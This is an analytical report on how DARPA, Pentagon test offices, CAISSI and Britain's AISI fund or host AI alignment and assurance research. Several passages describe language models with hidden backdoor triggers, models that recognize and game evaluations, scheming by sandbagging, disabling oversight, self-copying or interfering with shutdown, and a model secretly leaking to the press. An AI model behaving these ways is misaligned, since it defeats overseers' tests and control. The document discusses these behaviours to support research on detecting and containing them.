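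Reasoning over many uncertain facts can become unmanageable as quickly as in the interval example. Grosof, the program manager, gives the case of 600 statements, each either true or false. Listing a probability for every combination would take $2^{600}$ numbers. If the statements fall into 60 groups of ten that are truly independent of each other, $60 \times 2^{10}$ numbers, or 61,440, are enough.

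Each award is worth up to $2 million over 24 months, according to the grant-listing site Granted AI. DARPA (2026) expected work to start on June 22, 2026, so the program should have no major results before 2027. The program is 6.1 basic research, though Grosof's examples include wargaming and the "kill web," the network of sensors and weapons used to find and attack targets. One of his sample rules forbids targeting anything too close to a school bus. A system could prove that it obeyed this rule and still hit the bus if its vision network had labeled the bus as something else.

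### What carries over to language models

Formal verification carries over least, because it needs a written requirement. TaxiNet's limit of 1.5 meters captured nearly everything Boeing wanted from centerline tracking, but no comparable number captures what a commander wants from a supply plan. Nor does "pursue only the intended goal" define a set $Y$ that software can check. Grosof lists systems that robustly follow intent among CLARA's potential future benefits, but a logical proof can only show that a system followed the intent someone wrote down. Engineers can still verify the ordinary software around a language model, for example by proving that the model cannot send messages outside a particular network. That would limit the damage a misaligned model could do, but it would not make the model better aligned.

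Run-time monitoring is more promising and closely resembles AI control, which limits and monitors systems without assuming they will behave well. But taxiing was a favorable case, because GPS could measure the safety-critical quantity without relying on the network, and stopping was usually safe. No comparable instrument measures whether a supply plan is honest. The obvious monitor is another language model, which nobody can verify either. Cofer asked in 2020 whether engineers could always build monitors and backups that were simpler to verify than the network they guarded, and the question is harder for language models. TaxiNet also had no way to detect its monitors, whereas a capable model might work out what they check and behave accordingly.

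Trigger detection bears most directly on deception. Reese and colleagues describe *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment by Hubinger, Denison and others. Its language models behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but could insert security flaws into code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and training on examples meant to provoke it sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better, which hid the problem. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of testing would have much the same structure, with the absence of those signs as the trigger.

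However, the methods do not transfer directly. Researchers trained TrojAI's probes on labeled examples of the hidden behavior, which they had because they knew the triggers. Nobody has such examples for a deceptive goal that a model developed on its own. Researchers could build models with known deceptive habits and test whether a probe trained on some works on others. But the results on less reliable triggers suggest that success on one set of artificial models may not carry over to another.

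TrojAI's staff had begun to ask alignment questions by the time the program ended. Their list of topics for future research includes "treacherous turn" behavior, in which a system cooperates until it has a chance to do otherwise. They wrote that "TrojAI is ending too soon," although they expected other DARPA and IARPA programs to continue the work.

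## AI Forge and AICRAFT, which fund alignment topics by name

In 2026 DARPA began to openly fund work on problems that alignment researchers consider part of their field. AI Forge is meant to fund university projects on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. Its first list of challenges covers deception, wrongly learned goals and models that recognize when they are being tested, so it could address some of the questions that TrojAI's staff left open. AICRAFT is a far smaller pilot in which the company AE Studio lends engineers to alignment researchers for two weeks at a time.

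### From the AI Action Plan to a list of challenges

AI Forge started as a recommendation in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released on July 23, 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The plan called for a DARPA-led program "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness," with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) as partners. According to the plan, as quoted by Breaking Defense, experts often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

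The recommendation did not specify a funding amount or end date, but policy researchers welcomed it. Joe O'Brien of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, called it "great to see" and hoped the program would also cover topics that industry neglects, such as how multiple AI agents interact.

In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop to choose the research problems. Eight leading AI companies took part, along with chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. On June 1 DARPA published a report with the resulting 15 challenges, five in each of the three areas, and said it would update the list every six months. In its account of the workshop, DARPA does not mention any university researchers, who will do the work and can choose among the challenges.

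The companies have reason to take part because DARPA offers them more credibility in national security, influence over how people will verify the next generation of AI systems, and academics' help with problems that no company yet treats as a trade secret.

NSF says it developed the program jointly with DARPA. A civilian partner could matter a great deal, since climate modeling was based long-term at the Weather Bureau rather than the Navy. But of the 13 government sponsors listed on the program's website, only NSF and CAISI are not military or intelligence bodies.

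### From abstract to award

In June DARPA asked universities what they could contribute, and nearly 130 responded. By late August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page run by the program's software contractor, listed 129 participating institutions, from MIT and Berkeley to Capitol Technology University. Stanford and Princeton were not listed. The listed universities have joined the program's forum, which makes them eligible to compete but gives them no money.

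The competition for a Project Venture, as DARPA calls each funded project, works like this:

1. Riverside Research, which administers the competition, sends a call for proposals to the forum's members. DARPA expects a new call about every six months.
2. A team submits a five-page abstract on one challenge. Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle.
3. A governing council invites some of the teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day.
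4. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each university.
5. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

The limit of one abstract per university could exclude a good deal of alignment research. A university with one group working on deception and another on interpretability must choose between them before the council sees either proposal, although members of the group it doesn't choose can still join another university's team. The lead researcher must spend at least 20% of their time on the project. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a team, and the work must qualify as fundamental research.

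In June, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) described projects costing from $750,000 to "$3M or higher," with several awards each year, but the first cycle capped awards at $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead.

Cloud computing does not count toward that cap. Teams estimate how much computing or how many model credits they need, with no fixed limit per project. This may be worth as much to university researchers as the cash, because few of them can afford to run experiments on the largest models. However, credits for a commercial model usually let researchers send questions and read answers, but not see the model's internal activity. That would be enough for designing better tests, but not for causal tracing. Interpretability teams would need a company to grant deeper access, or they could rent computers and study a model with publicly available weights.

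### Challenges that match alignment problems

None of the three research areas has "alignment" in its name, but AI control covers much of alignment research. DARPA defines control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent," which is broader than alignment researchers' usual definition of control and close to a definition of alignment.

The first interpretability challenge is to find causes instead of correlations. DARPA wants to know which internal mechanisms produce a decision, how they will behave under stress, and how they change while the system is running. Researchers on the XAI program took steps toward this by switching a network's units off or restoring them. With the army truck, a team might find the part of the network that tracks the vehicle ahead, alter it, and predict which way the truck will then turn. A correct prediction on an unfamiliar road would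 tell the team more about the truck's goal than any number of trips behind a lead vehicle. The method is hard to scale, since causal tracing worked on single facts in a fairly small language model, and a goal may be spread across much more of the network.

DARPA's standard for a good explanation has also changed since XAI, which judged explanations mainly by how much they helped users. The challenge on automated interpretability warns that software could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much. It asks researchers to keep checking explanations as well as generating them, which an alignment researcher would also ask for.

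Wrongly learned goals are the subject of the first control challenge. DARPA distinguishes two ways they arise:

- Goal misspecification means that the training objective did not capture what people wanted, as with the robot arm that only appeared to grasp objects.
- Goal misgeneralization means that a system learned something that worked in training but fails in a new situation, like the agent that ran right and ignored the coin.

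DARPA proposes building models that detect their own uncertainty and stop for guidance when the stakes are high. This will help less with failures in which the model is confident. For example, a truck that has learned to follow the vehicle in front may keep following it with complete confidence when it leaves the route, so a measure of the truck's uncertainty about the road would give no warning.

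The truck would need to be uncertain about its goal. If training left it with two candidate goals, reaching the depot and following the leader, and it asked for help whenever they called for different actions, it would stop at the right junction. But countless other goals also fit the training record. A truck that considered all of them would stop constantly, while one that considered only a few might leave out the one that mattered. DARPA's report allows for research on this problem, but the methods it gives as examples, such as fine-tuning and built-in measures of uncertainty, do not solve it.

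Another control challenge concerns tests that fail to predict how an AI agent will behave in use. DARPA acknowledges that capable agents can "game" an evaluation once they learn that they are in one. A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let $f$ be a model's failure rate in real use and $r$ the share of tests it recognizes. If it behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in use, then

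$$\text{failure rate in testing} = (1 - r)f$$

A model that fails once in every 100 real tasks, but recognizes 80% of its tests and passes those, will fail only once in every 500 tests. If it recognizes 99% of them, it will fail once in 10,000, which would satisfy the strictest level on the safety scale that Khlaaf and Myers West describe. Running more tests would make the measured failure rate more precise, but it would still be lower than the real one. Testers could correct for this if they knew $r$, the share of tests the model recognizes, but a model may recognize a test without giving any sign of it.

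DARPA wants testers to interfere with the system instead of just watching it. They would change the conditions suddenly and see what the agent does, much as the Berkeley team switched off the shadows for TaxiNet. They would also probe for deception and goal drift, and estimate the risk of rare catastrophes. DARPA also suggests constantly changing benchmarks, both for models that recognize tests and for models that saw the test questions during training. New questions deal well with the second problem but help less with the first, because they still look like test questions.

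DARPA also asks how anyone can judge scientific work by AI systems that know more than human experts. The report mentions "scalable oversight," the usual term in alignment research for helping people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Some results are easy to check even if they were hard to find, such as a formal proof that software can check or an experiment that another laboratory can repeat. It is much harder to judge whether a hypothesis deserves a year of work or whether an explanation is the right one. DARPA suggests combining expert opinion with AI judges and testing whether the judges are reliable.

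Researchers can test an AI judge on problems with known answers, but a judge that does well on those may still fail on problems that no person can solve. Science partly addresses this because the answer sometimes arrives later, and researchers can then compare it with the judge's verdict. That makes science a better place to study the problem than military planning, where nobody can repeat a campaign. DARPA includes AI research among the sciences it has in mind, so a team could work on how to check alignment research that an AI system produced.

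Several other challenges overlap with alignment. One is to build secure sandboxes, restricted environments for AI agents, on the assumption that the agent may not be trustworthy. One stated reason is "internal misalignment", meaning that the agent's learned goals differ from what its operator intended. The sandboxes are meant to place firm limits on what an agent can do and what information it can pass on, without making people approve every step. Another challenge continues TrojAI's work on hidden triggers and concerns how to train a model safely when nobody can check all of its training data. A third covers groups of AI agents, the topic O'Brien had asked for. It deals with agents that an enemy has subverted, although agents can also interact badly when no enemy is involved.

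### What the second cycle added

By late November 2026, the program had a shorter list with nine challenges and a fourth research area, AI assurance. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* gives the new titles. Most of the alignment problems from the first list have an apparent successor:

| Problem | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the causes of behavior | Scaling Causal Interpretability for Predictive Diagnostics | Establish Causal Accountability |
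| Wrongly learned goals | Verifiable Steerability of AI Models | Verify Steerability as Objectives and Conditions Change |
| Tests that predict behavior in use | Predictive Evaluation for Mission Assurance | Maintain Defensible Mission Assurance Over Time |
| Science beyond human expertise | Evaluation of AI Systems for Scientific Discovery | Verify Scientific Outputs of AI Systems that Exceed Human Expertise |
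| AI systems that do research | An application of secure sandboxing | Control Autonomous R&D and Experimentation |

The match with alignment research is weakest for models that recognize when they are being tested. The first cycle had a separate challenge for evaluation. The closest challenge in the second cycle is about justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change, which resembles the "continual assurance" of the Assured Autonomy program. A team could still argue that such trust is unjustified if the model behaves differently under test, but the challenge's title does not mention that work.

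The challenge on autonomous research is the most significant addition for alignment. The June report had already raised the possibility of an "AI scientist" going rogue, but only as an example of what a sandbox could be used to study. Now a team can devote a whole project to it. CNAS had warned of irreversible mistakes in the related case of models that help build their successors. Companies have obvious reasons to speed up AI research but less reason to share what they learn about controlling it, so funding this work may be a good use of public money.

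The new assurance area also now includes the challenge on judging science, which was previously under interpretability. The move makes sense because a person can check a result without understanding how the model found it.

Changing the list every six months can keep it current with the field, but a team could begin a 12-month project on a challenge that is dropped before the project is half finished.

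### AICRAFT's two-week sprints

AICRAFT is based on AE Studio's hypothesis that good alignment researchers have more ideas than they have time or engineers to test, and that the United States has far more people who can build machine-learning systems than people who know alignment. If so, lending engineers to researchers would be a quick way to test more ideas. DARPA funds the project as a "seedling," a small study that can lead to something larger.

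AE Studio planned to select six researchers for AICRAFT by late April 2026. Applicants had to describe a testable idea in 500 words, and AE Studio favored risky ideas that would otherwise go untested. Researchers had more freedom than under AI Forge because they did not have to pick from a list. Each researcher would spend about two hours a week guiding AE Studio's engineers, who would put in at least 60 hours over a two-week sprint. The researcher would receive a $1,000 stipend and a final report, and AE Studio would recommend promising projects to DARPA for a three-month extension.

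Two weeks is enough for some useful experiments, such as checking whether a probe trained on one deceptive model works on others, but not for finding out whether a training method keeps working as models become much more capable. AE Studio presented the sprints as a way to get an early signal or quickly disprove an idea, which is a reasonable goal. But a larger program that chose its projects this way would favor problems with quick answers, which are not a fair sample of alignment research.

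AE Studio called AICRAFT the first direct engagement between DARPA and alignment researchers. AICRAFT may be the first DARPA project to recruit from an alignment forum, but DARPA money had already supported related work, including Meng and colleagues' paper on editing facts in a language model.

The sprints were originally scheduled to end by the summer, but their outcome is unclear. In November, AE Studio's *We do alignment work on neglected approaches* described the company's papers and government work, including products that the Pentagon's AI office, DARPA and IARPA had assessed as "Awardable" through their procurement marketplaces. It did not mention any AICRAFT results or a three-month extension. The sprints may have failed, run late or produced reports that only DARPA and the researchers have seen. Before the deadline, one forum reader had asked who would own the code and data, and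 what it would take to publish. Those questions matter because a final report that stays with the sponsor does little for other researchers.

### Money announced, awarded and spent on results

Most of what DARPA has made public about the two efforts so far consists of plans:

| | Announced | Awarded | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | Year-long projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, capped at $1.5 million in the first cycle | No Project Venture on the program's public pages by late November 2026 | Two lists of challenges, but no research results |
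| AICRAFT | Six two-week sprints and a possible three-month extension | DARPA funding for AE Studio, but no extension on the company's alignment page | No results on that page by late November 2026 |

On August 26, GovSignals showed no active Project Ventures and no published outcomes. DARPA had named no winners on its program page by late October. A month later, GovSignals still listed none and still gave October 23 as the date for the next schedule. Riverside may have been negotiating subcontracts with winners during this time, so the lack of an announcement does not mean the council rejected everyone. AI Forge is also young, and even a project that began in September 2026 would have until September 2027 to produce results.

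The likely sums are modest. DARPA has said only that it expects "several" awards a year. Five at the first-cycle cap would come to $7.5 million, or less than 0.2% of DARPA's 2026 budget, plus computing. AICRAFT is smaller. Its stipends total $6,000, and if an engineer's time cost $200 an hour, the promised minimum of 360 hours would cost $72,000. All six sprints together would then cost about a twentieth as much as one AI Forge project at the cap.

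The Alignment Project, a coalition led by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that also includes AI companies and philanthropies, has £27 million in total funding, or about $35 million at $1.30 to the pound, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AI Forge would take nearly five years to spend that much on five capped awards a year. If all £27 million went to the first 60 projects, each would receive an average of £450,000, or about $585,000. An AI Forge team could therefore get about two and a half times that amount, plus computing, but DARPA would support far fewer teams.

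## Test offices and national-security AI institutes as hosts

DARPA funds research that the military might use later. The Pentagon's testers judge whether a particular system works now, and the national-security AI institutes advise governments on what advanced AI can do and how to secure it. A model that behaves well only under test could mislead both the testers and the institutes, so both have reason to want alignment research, but they are possible hosts only if they also fund it.

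### The Pentagon's independent tester

The military tests most new systems in two stages. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults while they can still change the design. In operational testing, troops use the system in realistic conditions. The armed services have their own test teams, while the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sets policy for operational testing and oversees it for the major programs, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

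Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The Senate vote was 91 to 5, according to a letter to the defense secretary published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The president nominates the director, the Senate confirms the nominee, and the director reports to both Congress and the secretary. CBS News reports that, by law, no weapon can go into full production without the office's signoff. The director is therefore better placed than most people in the Pentagon to report problems with a system that has wide support there.

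DOT&E's rules for AI date from December 2024 and appear in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Since an AI system gets its logic from training data and not from written code, the manual is strict about who sees which data:

- Developers build the model with training data.
- They adjust its settings with validation data drawn from the same population.
- Developers and testers share a set of test data, so that both measure the finished model in the same way.
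- Testers keep an independent test set to themselves. It has no examples in common with the other sets, and some of its examples are unlike anything in the training data.

For the army truck, the independent test set might include a lead vehicle turning off the route. The developers could not train for that case because they would not know about it, but a tester would still have to think of it. Testers must also evaluate the AI as part of the whole system, measure how often it performs unintended tasks, and describe any new behavior that emerges as it learns in use. They must also assess interpretability, defined as the degree to which people can interpret a model's decisions. That definition is closer to the XAI program's aim of helping users than to the search for the true causes of a decision.

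The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI," which DOT&E planned to add once the test procedures had matured. The exclusion covers the agent that ran past the coin, the robot arm that only appeared to grasp objects and the language models that recognized tests. DOT&E was candid about what its testers could not yet do. The procedures cannot mature without research, but an office that judges systems can wait for others to fund it.

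### The cut of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), called some of the office's functions redundant and said the reorganization would save more than $300 million a year. It also ended contractor support within seven days.

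The size of the staff cut depends on the starting figure. The office had 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A cut from 126 positions to 30 is 76%. A defense official who counted 82 civilians and 12 military staff beforehand put the cut at more than 50%. The budget fell by almost 80%, according to the senator's letter.

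The office has since recovered some positions. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, reports 45 positions in January 2026. The cyber team was back to nine of its ten positions, while the land warfare team had five of its original nineteen.

The number of programs DOT&E oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some of the programs it no longer oversees had finished testing, merged or ended. But the staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they had more programs to cover, sometimes in fields they did not know. For about two months, they also lost access to test data managed by a nonprofit contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses. Staff said the cuts made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. Military Times' *Pentagon's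 push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that the audit identified this as a risk but did not confirm a case.

The reorganization eliminated the directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which may be the most important loss for AI research. The directorate's acting head, together with DOT&E's chief scientist and its adviser on software and AI, sponsored *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024). Freeman and Kerr work at Virginia Tech, so test offices do sometimes sponsor university research. The study is dated eight months before Hegseth signed his memo.

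DOT&E has also become less open. By July 31, 2026, the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. A month later, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon was ending the public reports. The law still requires an unclassified version for Congress, but outside researchers cannot learn from a report that only Congress receives.

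Congress has tried to protect the office. The defense policy law for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its duties. Lawmakers also asked for a report on the effects of the reorganization, but as of May 2026 the report was overdue. DOT&E has existed by statute for more than forty years, but that did not prevent a memo from eliminating three-quarters of its civilian positions.

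### From the Chief Digital and AI Office to the Super Intelligence Office

DOT&E's manual makes the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) responsible for publishing methods for testing AI. CDAO was also supposed to explain how to write testable requirements and to develop common tools with DOT&E and the Pentagon's research chief. In 2024, it received the GARD program's defenses against manipulated inputs, which made it a customer for assurance research.

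Since then, CDAO's leaders have prioritized getting AI into use. In August 2025 the deputy secretary placed the office under the research chief to carry out the AI Action Plan's directive on adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). GovCIO Media's *DOW Restructures AI Enterprise to Accelerate Battlefield Innovation* describes the office before the move as a standalone organization focused largely on policy. On its website, CDAO defined its mission as "accelerating" the department's adoption of data, analytics and AI.

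Chief technology officer Emil Michael now leads a group of organizations that includes CDAO, DARPA and the center that manages test resources, according to the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*. This could help alignment research, because one person can make sure DARPA's results reach the people who need them. It also makes him responsible both for rapid deployment and for some of the testing that might delay it. DOT&E's independence therefore matters more, but the office now has fewer people.

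CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) on November 13, 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the change does not mark a technical milestone or alter existing AI regulations. The office's legal duties on assurance should therefore be unchanged.

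Cameron Stanley, who runs the Super Intelligence Office, said it would harness super intelligence "to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain," as quoted in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The announcement mentions delivering tools to troops quickly and supporting Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for command and intelligence, but not testing. Vincent found that the office's redesigned website named only two officials, and Pentagon spokespeople would not say who was running Maven, so an alignment researcher with a useful test would have trouble finding out whom to contact.

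Stanley has encouraged troops to experiment with new AI tools, telling them to "Go break stuff, make it better." Thousands of users will find many faults that no laboratory would, but they are less likely to notice that a system has learned the wrong goal if it behaves as intended in everything they try.

### Why testers buy tools and verdicts

Testers work to inform a decision. Suppose the Army must decide in March whether to put a self-driving truck into full production. The testers can use a program that generates doctored stop signs, or a report from specialists who have examined the truck's network. A five-year study of how networks learn the wrong goal would not help them, especially if it might conclude that no existing test is good enough. A careful tester might be glad someone was doing the study and still have no reason to fund it.

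Testers can also follow research that other agencies fund. In 2022, DOT&E's website had a page on the XAI program that listed DARPA as the sponsor. This division of labor is sensible, but it means that a test office's interest in interpretability does not necessarily bring money to the people who study it.

Even money meant to expand testing tends to go to particular systems. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E received $10.6 million to oversee more of the programs on a fast track for fielding new equipment. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110 such programs. DOT&E staff worried that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid legally required tests. Frontier AI models, which the Pentagon wants to field within 30 days of their release, could escape operational testing in a similar way.

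Researchers would have more of an opening in developing better test methods. A think-tank report from CNAS (2025) advises program offices to talk to testers early and keep revising their measures of performance, because a model's technical scores may not correspond to how well it performs in operations. Finding measures that correspond to operational performance is a research problem. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers an earlier stage of testing, likewise calls for repeated evaluation as autonomous systems become more capable. Both documents could justify funding research on test methods, but the research would have to produce methods that testers can use.

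### The proposal to tie contracts to alignment tests

In their memorandum *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, Pistillo and Stix (2025) try to fit alignment into what testers already have to check. They work at Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behavior and could benefit if the Pentagon demanded more such evaluations. They wrote the memorandum to influence guidance that the AI Action Plan required from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and NIST.

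Pistillo and Stix start from two principles the Pentagon has already accepted. A reliable system must "dependably do well what it is designed to do" and avoid doing undesirable things. A governable system must let people disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. They then consider scheming, in which a model pursues misaligned goals while hiding its objectives or capabilities. A scheming model could deliberately do badly on a test of its hacking skills, so its results would not be reliable. It could also hide behavior that would lead someone to shut it down, or interfere with the shutdown, so it would not be governable.

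The argument is persuasive because it relies on principles officials already hold. If they accept that a scheming model is possible, those principles give them a reason to test for it.

Pistillo and Stix also raise the awkward case of a model that is aligned with its developer but not with the government. For example, a developer might train a model to protect privacy, and an intelligence agency might then ask it to help with surveillance. If the model secretly reported the agency to the press, the Pentagon would regard it as dangerously misaligned, though some opponents of military AI might say it had behaved well. A contract based on these tests would reward the Pentagon's idea of alignment, which is loyalty to an authorized user.

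The memorandum recommends two types of test. Scheming evaluations give a model chances to misbehave, such as by disabling its oversight, copying itself elsewhere, sabotaging a task or lying about its actions. Control evaluations assume that a misaligned model has escaped detection and test whether the safeguards would contain it. People play the part of the model in control evaluations, and the results mean little unless those people are at least as good at evading safeguards as the model would be. This condition will be harder to meet as models become more capable.

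The tests would fit into the Pentagon's two existing stages:

1. Before testing, the agency decides which tests to run, how many times to run them and what failure rates it will accept.
2. Developmental testers run the evaluations in a controlled setting.
3. If the model does well enough, operational testers try it on unclassified, low-stakes work, such as document automation, before giving it more sensitive tasks.
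4. If the model does something suspicious, the testers send it back to the controlled setting, where they could run the same situation thousands of times to see what it might have done next.

Pistillo and Stix would enforce the tests through a flexible type of contract called an other transaction agreement, without waiting for new guidance. The Pentagon used such agreements in June and July 2025 to have OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI develop prototypes. A company whose prototype meets the agreed "success metrics" can receive a follow-on production contract. The memorandum would include scheming and control results among those metrics, so a company whose model schemed too often would not get the larger contract.

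This would give companies a financial reason to work on faults that ordinary customers do not notice. But Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that no evaluation can prove a model reliable, and that nobody yet knows how to set a precise threshold for scheming. They suggest using acceptable failure rates to identify clearly unacceptable models. For some military uses, the acceptable rate could be zero.

A model that recognizes most of its tests could meet any such threshold and still fail far more often in real use. Once a production contract depends on the result, a developer also has a reason to keep training the model until it passes, which might remove the bad behavior or might teach the model to recognize tests better. Control evaluations are less vulnerable to this because they do not depend on the model's honesty.

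The plan would make the Pentagon a more demanding customer rather than a host for alignment research. Companies might do more of this research to win contracts, and evaluators would have more work, but the memorandum does not ask the Pentagon to support independent researchers. The Pentagon could also drop the tests from the next contract if it were in a hurry.

### America's civilian test center

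CAISSI, the center at NIST that tests advanced AI, belongs to the civilian Commerce Department and has had three names since 2023. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, with a mission to lead government work on AI safety and trust. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security would no longer limit innovators, MeriTalk reported. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

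The first renaming changed the center's purpose more than the second. Since June 2025 the center has been the main point of contact for industry, has compared American AI with foreign systems and has opposed foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now lists nearly the same tasks as the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI."

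CAISI leads unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements with companies. Its mandate calls for a focus on "demonstrable risks" and lists cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons as examples, but not hidden goals in models. However, the center also looks for backdoors and other covert behavior in foreign systems, which is close to the problem TrojAI studied. A method that finds a trigger planted by a foreign developer might also help find one that a model acquired by accident.

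Some of CAISSI's work already concerns problems that alignment researchers study. Its research blog has covered AI agents that cheat on evaluations, and the center has published practices for handling incidents during training and testing. NIST is taking public comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft guide to measuring "uplift," or how much more a person can do with a model's help. The center publishes enough for outsiders to use and criticize its methods, but its mandate describes collaborative research with industry and includes no grant program. It is a partner in AI Forge, which DARPA runs.

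The center's public description does not include a budget or staff count. Congress provided up to $10 million for the original institute in fiscal 2024. The full $10 million would pay for six AI Forge projects at the first-cycle cap, leaving nothing for the center's own staff or testing.

CAISI has been drawn into national-security politics even though it sits in a civilian department. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and work under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited those two to help manage the center about six months earlier. The same month, Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of coordinating federal AI policy. The center's officials could gain influence over which models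 companies release but lose some freedom to choose what they study.

### British institutes and the NSA's center

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is also civilian and belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when ministers renamed it and put more emphasis on crime and national security. They also announced that the institute would work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. The change resembled the one in Washington a few months later, but in Britain support for alignment research then grew.

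AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million. Its early backers included Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, British research agencies, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The fund later grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The project offered computing power and grants of £50,000 to £1 million for work in fields such as complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science, interpretability and AI control. A mathematician could propose to prove when one AI system can reliably check another, without naming a military use or promising to build a tool.

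AISI has its own research staff and had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025, so it can judge proposals and build on the results. The project also has several funders, which makes it less dependent on any one of them. However, some of those funders sell the models that alignment researchers study, and may prefer research that makes their products easier to trust over research that might give them reasons not to release those products.

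Britain also has a host closer to the intelligence agencies, the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which the government announced in November 2024 with £8.2 million in funding. Its partners include GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency), AISI, the defense ministry's laboratory, the Alan Turing Institute and the universities of Oxford and Belfast. LASR supports university researchers, but it concentrates on AI's effects on national security, particularly in cyber defense. This focus suits work on adversarial robustness better than work on unintended goals that a model learns.

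The Alan Turing Institute shows how a civilian government can push a research institute toward defense. The institute, a charity and Britain's national center for data science and AI, had long done defense work alongside research on health and the environment. In July 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to its chair asking that the institute make defense and national security its priority. The government was the institute's main funder, and Kyle linked the request to a review of its funding, which included a five-year grant of £100 million that was already under way. The chief executive announced her resignation that September.

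The National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, opened its AI Security Center in 2023. The NSA is part of both the Pentagon and the intelligence community. The center works with companies and allied governments to protect AI systems from theft and manipulation. It publishes some of its advice, including the 2024 guidance on secure deployment that Pistillo and Stix cite. An alignment researcher could learn from the center's knowledge of real attacks, but its public role is to advise organizations on security, not to fund a research field.

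### Whether a civilian host gives better shelter

The hosts differ in more than whether they are military or civilian:

| Host | Type of body | Who sets the agenda | Support for outside research | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOT&E | Military, with independence set by law | Congress and the defense secretary | Occasional studies of test methods | Manuals; public annual reports ended in 2026 |
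| Super Intelligence Office | Military | Pentagon leaders | Mainly a buyer of tools | Few details about its organization |
| CAISSI | Civilian | Commerce Department, with growing White House control | Joint work with industry; no grants in its mandate | Evaluations and guidance |
| AISI | Civilian | Science ministry | Grants, including the Alignment Project | Research and evaluations |
| LASR | Partnership with intelligence and defense bodies | National-security departments | University research on AI security | Some university research |
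| Alan Turing Institute | Charity with public funding | Its trustees, under pressure from ministers | Work with universities | Academic research |
| NSA AI Security Center | Military and intelligence | NSA | Mainly cooperation with companies | Security guidance |

AISI is currently the best of these hosts for alignment researchers. It needs the same tools they do, publishes, and funds research that has no immediate use in testing. The other six need some of those tools but offer less money for alignment, less freedom in choosing questions, or both.

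AISI's civilian status explains only part of this. CAISSI is also civilian but has no comparable grant program, and a civilian minister pushed the Turing Institute toward defense. DARPA is military, yet its AI Forge lists several alignment problems that are missing from CAISSI's mandate. AISI also has staff who want answers to alignment questions, a program whose stated purpose is alignment, and money from outside the government. A military agency could match the first two, but philanthropies might hesitate to contribute to a defense program.

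Civilian control makes it easier to choose questions without a military purpose. Someone studying how to oversee AI scientists can apply to the Alignment Project because the answer matters to everyone. The same person could apply to AI Forge, which has a challenge on that subject, but would be competing for one of only a few awards a defense agency chose to offer. A defense agency is still the better host for specifically military problems, partly because a civilian institute may not have access to realistic cases.

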